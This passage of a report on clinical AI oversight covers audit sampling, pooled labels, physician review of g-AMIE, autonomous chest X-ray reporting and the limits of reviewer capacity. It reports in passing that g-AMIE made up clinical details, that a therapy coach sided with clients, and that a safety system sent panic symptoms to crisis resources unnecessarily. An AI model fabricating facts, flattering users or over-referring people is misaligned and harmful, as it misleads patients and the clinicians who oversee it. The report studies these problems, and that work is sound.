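max [*M*(before, G) − *M*(after, G)], with at least *r* patients in G

and list it as an open problem. The minimum size *r* prevents the search from choosing a handful of unlucky patients, but it isn't enough. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% in each of 40 groups, and the hospital has 20 labelled bleeds from each. There is an 83% chance that at least one group will appear to have a sensitivity of 75% or less. The hospital should therefore measure the worst group again on fresh labels before it acts.

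### Pooling labels across hospitals

Hospitals that use the same detector could combine their labels. If 20 hospitals each labelled 400 random scans, they would have about 400 bleeds and could estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within three percentage points. A group with 5% of the patients would contribute about 20 bleeds, as many as one hospital now has across all its patients. A city radiology service has already collected labels on this scale. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports more than 1,000 labelled scans for each of three detectors over at least 15 months, with between 238 and 580 bleeds per detector.

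Pooling works only if the hospitals are similar enough for the combined figure to apply to each. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) lists differences in patients, medical practice, equipment settings and disease frequency that can change an AI's performance between sites. In Topff and colleagues' study, the rate of confirmed misses was 0.1% at the general hospital and 0.3% at the cancer centre.

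A pooled average can also hide a failing hospital. If the detector's sensitivity is 92% at 19 hospitals and 52% at the twentieth, the average is still 90%. The failing hospital's own sample would probably reveal a fall that large, since the detector would find only about ten of 20 bleeds. A fall to 75% would be much harder to recognise, because nearly one hospital in 20 would have a result that low by chance even if its true sensitivity were 90%.

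One compromise is to weight each hospital's own result against the average:

estimate = *k* × local result + (1 − *k*) × pooled result

The weight *k* is larger when hospitals differ a lot and when the local sample is large. If true sensitivities typically vary by five points between hospitals and a local result has a standard error of 6.7 points, *k* is 25 / (25 + 45), or 0.36. A hospital with a local result of 75% and a pooled result of 90% would get an estimate of about 85%. This is sensible for an ordinary hospital, but it would be too high for one where sensitivity really is unusually low.

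Large hospitals can dominate a pool too. Of the 44 hospitals in Pettet and colleagues' audit, 19 together supplied only about 10% of the scans, an average of around seven scans and fewer than one bleed per hospital. The audit's 85.7% figure is therefore good evidence about the service as a whole but almost no evidence about any one of those 19 hospitals.

Combining published studies is cheaper but less reliable. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage* rates the certainty of the evidence as low, because of how the studies selected patients and because their AI models and datasets differed. Hospitals that plan to pool their labels should agree in advance on what counts as a bleed, sample scans the same way, and record the detector's version. They can estimate sensitivity by sharing only counts, but to search for unnamed groups they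 would also need to share the images or numerical descriptions of the images.

### Data that would settle the mix

Andersen and colleagues found that few of the publications they reviewed gave reasons for their choice of monitoring method. A direct comparison of random and targeted labels would require experts to label every scan in a large set, including the scans that no model disputed.

Twenty hospitals could build a set of labeled scans by each contributing 100 expert hours. Two blinded readers could label each of 20,000 random scans, which would include about 1,000 bleeds, about 100 of them missed by the detector. Researchers could then hide the labels and repeatedly reveal 400 of them, using different mixes of random and targeted selection, from entirely random to entirely targeted. For each mix, they would record how many misses they found, how often the confidence interval contained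 the true sensitivity, whether they discovered a group or hospital where the detector was failing, and how many minutes the experts needed. The best mix will probably depend on the purpose, since a hospital repairing a detector needs examples of its errors and a regulator needs an upper bound on their number.

A much cheaper study could use existing audits and would need no new expert labels. The value of targeting depends mainly on the share of a detector's misses that a second model disputes, and researchers can measure that by running the second model on misses from a random audit. Pettet and colleagues' audit includes 16 such misses. If a second model disputed 13 of them, the estimated share would be 81%, with an interval from 57% to 93%. Researchers could also run the second model on the 1,134 scans that the detector correctly passed as clear, to see how many disputed scans experts would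 have to read to find those misses.

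## Whether expert review can keep up with volume

Random audits and targeted review both leave most of an AI's outputs unchecked. Some clinicians and regulators find that unacceptable and want a qualified person to approve every output before it affects a patient. Others would have experts read only a sample, plus the cases that software flags as exceptions.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient. In systemic oversight, a developer looks for drift across many cases and retrains the model. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces regulations and contracts. The dispute is about how much real-time oversight a hospital needs if its systemic oversight is good.

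Several hospital leaders think checking everything is already impossible. Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* quotes Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at Penn Medicine, who called relying on a human in the loop unsustainable because people are bad at watching algorithms. "Plus, there are not enough humans," he added. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care said physicians won't check every summary and citation, and don't always need to.

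### More cases and more systems

Volume can grow because one system handles more cases or because a hospital runs more systems. Suppose the hospital with AI-written discharge summaries goes from 20,000 a year to 200,000, with the same software and mix of patients. At 20 minutes each, reading every summary would take 67,000 hours a year instead of 6,700. But a random audit of 300 summaries would be almost as precise as before, because precision depends on how many summaries the experts check and hardly at all on the share of the total they check. If 6% of summaries contain a serious error, the margin of error is 2.67 percentage points at the lower volume and 2.69 at the higher one.

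This is the best argument for sampling, but it applies only to the error rate. The number of faulty summaries still rises from 1,200 to 12,000, and the audit corrects only the few it samples. A hospital that wants to limit the number of errors needs more labels as volume grows. To rule out more than 100 cases a year of a very dangerous error, it would need about 600 checks that find no such error at the lower volume and 6,000 at the higher one.

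New systems are more expensive to audit, because labels for a sepsis score can't be used to audit a discharge summariser. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova Health, in Virginia, has about 70 AI features in use and is adding 12 or more a month. Mount Sinai, in New York, has more than 100 AI uses in operation. If each of Inova's features needed 100 hours of auditing a year, the total would be 7,000 hours, which is the work of about four full-time clinicians. After another year at the same pace, Inova would have more than 210 features and need nearly 13 clinicians. These are upper estimates, since some hospital AI handles billing and back-office work that no clinician needs to check.

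The review work grows when each version of a system has to be checked at each site. A summariser that runs at three hospitals and is updated twice during the year has three versions, which gives nine combinations of version and site. Checking 300 summaries for each combination, at 20 minutes per summary, would take 900 hours. Pooling similar sites would reduce this, and checking subgroups of patients separately would add to it.

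Inova used to track its AI in Word documents and spreadsheets. It now uses a platform from the company Signal 1, and the two worked together to develop standard sets of measures for different types of AI. Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, says these sets cover about 95% of what is needed to monitor a new tool. This should save a lot of set-up work, but someone still has to supply the right answers for measures such as whether a summary is complete. Mount Sinai, which has a dedicated lab for testing its higher-risk tools, is still finding out whether the platform saves staff time. Its chief digital transformation officer, Robbie Freeman, says the hospital can't yet automate the full process.

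### A physician approves every plan

Live supervision is the most demanding form of case-by-case review. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), physicians at a Boston clinic continuously monitored patients' conversations with AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot. The researchers describe this supervision as resource-intensive but possibly a gold standard for safety. It also required patients to use a laptop or desktop computer instead of a phone, which kept some from using AMIE.

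Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version called g-AMIE that lets the physician review the case later:

1. **Interview.** g-AMIE asks the patient about symptoms and history but gives no individual medical advice. A second AI agent checks each reply and rewrites any that contain such advice.
2. **Draft.** g-AMIE writes a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and a message to the patient.
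3. **Review.** A physician reads the note and the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The Google-funded study used 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. Two control groups, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, interviewed the same actors under the same rules. Experienced physicians reviewed all the drafts without knowing who had produced them. They accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases (93.3%). Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation did in an earlier study.

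The edits didn't reliably help. Independent physicians judged that they improved the diagnoses in only four of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made them worse in 13. They also thought the reviewer had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43% of cases. Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations: the reviewers had no training in the task, they couldn't contact the patient themselves, and physicians often disagree about what makes a good note. The reviewers did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had made up. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that a physician's approval makes each plan safer.

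If each case takes 40% less time, the same physicians can handle about 67% more patients. Beyond that, each additional patient requires more physician time.

### Clinicians read a sample and the exceptions

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach for clients to talk to between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik et al., 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations over ten months. Clinical psychologists wrote the coach's instructions and test cases. During each conversation, a separate language model checks for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If it detects a serious one, it pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist.

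Another language model scores every conversation afterwards, and psychologists and social workers read a selection:

- They give priority to conversations in which the safety system intervened.
- They sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations at higher rates.
- They read a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline.

Reviewers noticed that the automated safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the system's thresholds. They also found that the coach tended to take the client's side in conflicts with other people. The coach's memory of earlier conversation was making this worse, so the company shortened it. Scult and colleagues report that later evaluations showed less one-sided agreement and fewer unnecessary interruptions, with no loss in detecting real danger.

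Reviewers confirmed problems in flagged conversations at about four times the rate in unflagged ones. That makes flagging a good way to use reviewers' time, but it may still miss most of the problems. If *f* is the share of conversations flagged, the share of all problem conversations among them is

4*f* / (4*f* + 1 − *f*)

This is only 31% with 10% flagged, and 63% with 30% flagged. Scult and colleagues don't report *f* or how many conversations the clinicians read. Three of the five researchers work for Grow Therapy, and the other two advise or collaborate with it.

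Scult and colleagues argue that clinicians can't review every output at this scale. The numbers only partly support that. At five minutes each, reading all the conversations would take about 29,000 hours in ten months, or roughly 21 full-time clinicians. But over half of the more than 25,000 clinicians in the company's network have at least one client who uses the coach. Split among those clinicians, the work comes to fewer than 30 conversations each over the ten months. Treating therapists can already open their clients' conversations, so reading everything afterwards might be feasible. Approving every message before the client sees it would be much harder, because a client who writes at midnight would have to wait for an answer. Attention is also a problem. In research that Scult and colleagues cite, even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes.

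### Reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider going further in the UK. Under their proposal, an AI would report the chest X-rays it classifies as normal with no human involvement, and radiologists would read the rest. To monitor the AI, radiologists could also report a random sample of the X-rays it had classified as normal. This is currently illegal in the UK because radiation rules require a human to sign off every report.

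The case for letting AI report X-rays autonomously is a shortage of radiologists. Nash and colleagues report that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, a gap that could reach 40% by 2028, and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. They cite studies in which AI set up for autonomous reporting detected over 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones.

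If 600 of every 1,000 X-rays were normal, the AI would clear between 168 and 402 of them, along with up to four of the 400 abnormal ones. Radiologists would still read about 600 to 830. The NHS performs over 7 million chest X-rays a year, according to the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*. At the same rates, the AI could report up to 28,000 abnormal X-rays a year as normal. Radiologists would miss some of these too, and not all of the abnormalities would matter to the patient.

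The NHS has begun with less ambitious uses. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) analyses an algorithm that two trusts were using as decision support. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at five hospital sites, in which the AI was tested without affecting patients' care. The government plans to give every NHS trust in England an AI "second pair of eyes" by 2029, with clinicians remaining in control.

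A second reader can create a lot of work if someone has to resolve every disagreement. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* describes a trial in which the AI and the radiologist differed on 30% of 93,326 X-rays, or about 28,000. Looking at those would take 23 hours at three seconds each, the pace of the vendor's radiologist in the Dutch study described earlier, or 1,400 hours at three minutes each.

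Removing the normal X-rays also leaves radiologists with mainly difficult or abnormal images. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists may then tire faster and lose their sense of what normal looks like. One remedy they suggest is to mix some of the X-rays the AI classified as normal back into the reading list. If the hospital picks those at random, the same readings can serve as the audit.

### Learning which cases to pass to a doctor

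Flagging rules usually consider only how likely the AI is to be wrong. *Deferral* also considers whether a human would do better. A model learns which cases to answer itself and which to pass to an expert. In a simple version, it passes on a case when

P(expert is right) − P(AI is right) > *c*

where *c* represents the cost of the expert's time. Let *c* be 0.1. If the bleed detector has a 55% chance of being right about a scan and the radiologist has a 90% chance, the difference is 0.35 and the scan goes to her. If a scan is so blurred that both have a 55% chance, the difference is 0 and passing it on would waste her time. A rule based only on the AI's uncertainty would treat the two scans the same way.

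To learn when to defer to an expert, a model needs cases with both a known right answer and the expert's own prediction, which takes more of the expert's time. A 2023 method by Hemmer and colleagues needs only a small number of expert predictions and generates artificial ones for the remaining cases.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveHAI*, address the same shortage, but their method combines the doctor's answer with the AI's instead of choosing between them. In their example, a pathologist looks at a colon slide and says "adenoma", a type of growth. From her past answers, the software estimates that this means a 66% chance of adenoma and a 21% chance of a serrated growth. The AI gives 31% and 63%. The software multiplies the two probabilities for each diagnosis and rescales the results to add up to one:

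adenoma = (0.66 × 0.31) / (0.66 × 0.31 + 0.21 × 0.63 + 0.13 × 0.06) = 0.59

The last term is for a normal slide. The combined answer is therefore adenoma, although the AI alone would have chosen serrated.

ActiveHAI also chooses which cases the doctor diagnoses while it learns how reliable she is. It picks cases where its estimate of her reliability is moderately uncertain. On colon slides, the pathologist alone was right 64.7% of the time and the AI alone 68.3%. Combining the two reached 74.3% with eight of her predictions for each of the three diagnoses, compared with 77.1% with all her predictions. Choosing the cases helped only slightly, since eight random predictions per diagnosis gave 74.0%.

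This is a cheap way to learn a doctor's strengths, but it doesn't reduce her workload, because she still has to read every slide. Deferral does reduce it, but the model may fail to send her cases where the AI is confident and wrong, so the hospital still needs a random audit. The estimate of her accuracy may also become wrong once she reads only the difficult cases.

### When output outgrows reviewers

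Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that AI output can grow beyond any realistic number of reviewers. If *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a year, *L* the time each one takes and *C* the reviewers' available time, proper review is possible only while

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Suppose the load, *V* × *L*, grows by a fixed percentage each year, while hiring adds a fixed number of reviewers. The load will then eventually exceed capacity, however much spare time there was at the start. Without any hiring, this takes

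*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*) years

where *s* is capacity divided by the current load and *g* is the load's growth rate. Reviewers with twice the time they need would run out in 2.6 years at 30% growth. Hiring 10% of the original staff every year would extend that to 3.9 years. A 40% cut in time per case, like g-AMIE's, would postpone the problem by about 1.9 years without hiring. Slowing the growth itself helps much more, so Naito proposes limiting how much work enters review.

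The mathematics is sound, but the argument depends on growth rates that Naito assumes rather than measures in clinics. The evidence of rapid growth comes from fields where anyone can submit work. Japanese patent applications, for example, rose to 2.7 times the previous month's number in December 2025. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from the argument, because the institution controls its caseload and better supervision may keep pace.

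The exception fits the bleed detector because it produces one result per scan, and reading scans faster doesn't cause more head injuries. But a controlled caseload isn't enough if staffing falls behind demand, as the worsening shortage of UK radiologists shows. AI can also create work from old cases. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia used it to search a year of past MRIs for possible neurological conditions, and its chief digital officer, Luis Taveras, told Becker's that the team was too small to handle the findings. The exception fits the coaching tool less well, since clients can start a conversation whenever they like.

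Sampling avoids much of the problem because the work then grows with the number of systems instead of with *V*. A hospital can control that number more than a patent office can control the number of applications, because the hospital can refuse to switch on a tool until it has time to audit it. Pfeffer recommends a similar calculation for the care that follows an AI's findings. Before launching a tool that reads heart scans, Stanford asks how many more cardiologists it would need.

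### Accountability and the law

The main argument for case-by-case approval is that someone has to be responsible for each patient's care. Vedadi and colleagues designed g-AMIE for this reason so that a licensed physician is accountable for every diagnosis and plan. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?* (2026) reports that delegates at a European radiology congress heard a similar view, that the human is ultimately responsible for what the AI misses. The public may agree. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

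The instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the professional who uses it responsible for every resulting decision. That rule is hard to apply to autonomous reporting, where no professional is involved. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital, and Nash and colleagues expect court cases to help settle the question. UK imaging bodies have asked for regulation that sets out clear accountability and reflects workforce capacity, according to Digital Health's *Clinicians must lead on AI in healthcare, say medical bodies* (2026).

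A clinician's signature is a weak safeguard if she has no time to read what she signs. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. Accountability is therefore a good reason to name a responsible clinician, but it doesn't show that she has to read every output. Accountability is a stronger reason to read every output when the outputs are diagnoses or treatment plans, because one unnoticed error can seriously harm a patient and a later audit can't undo the harm.

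Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. As Naito summarises it, they must be able to monitor the system's operation and to detect and address anomalies. That wording doesn't obviously require someone to approve each output. These duties don't apply yet, and the postponed dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

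US requirements are more scattered. Scult and colleagues report that Illinois, Nevada and Utah have passed laws restricting or banning AI chatbots in mental healthcare, and that New York was expected to follow with stricter rules. The American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance emphasises substantive oversight by clinicians. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its voluntary risk framework, asks organisations to define and document their human oversight. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on monitoring plans is addressed to manufacturers.
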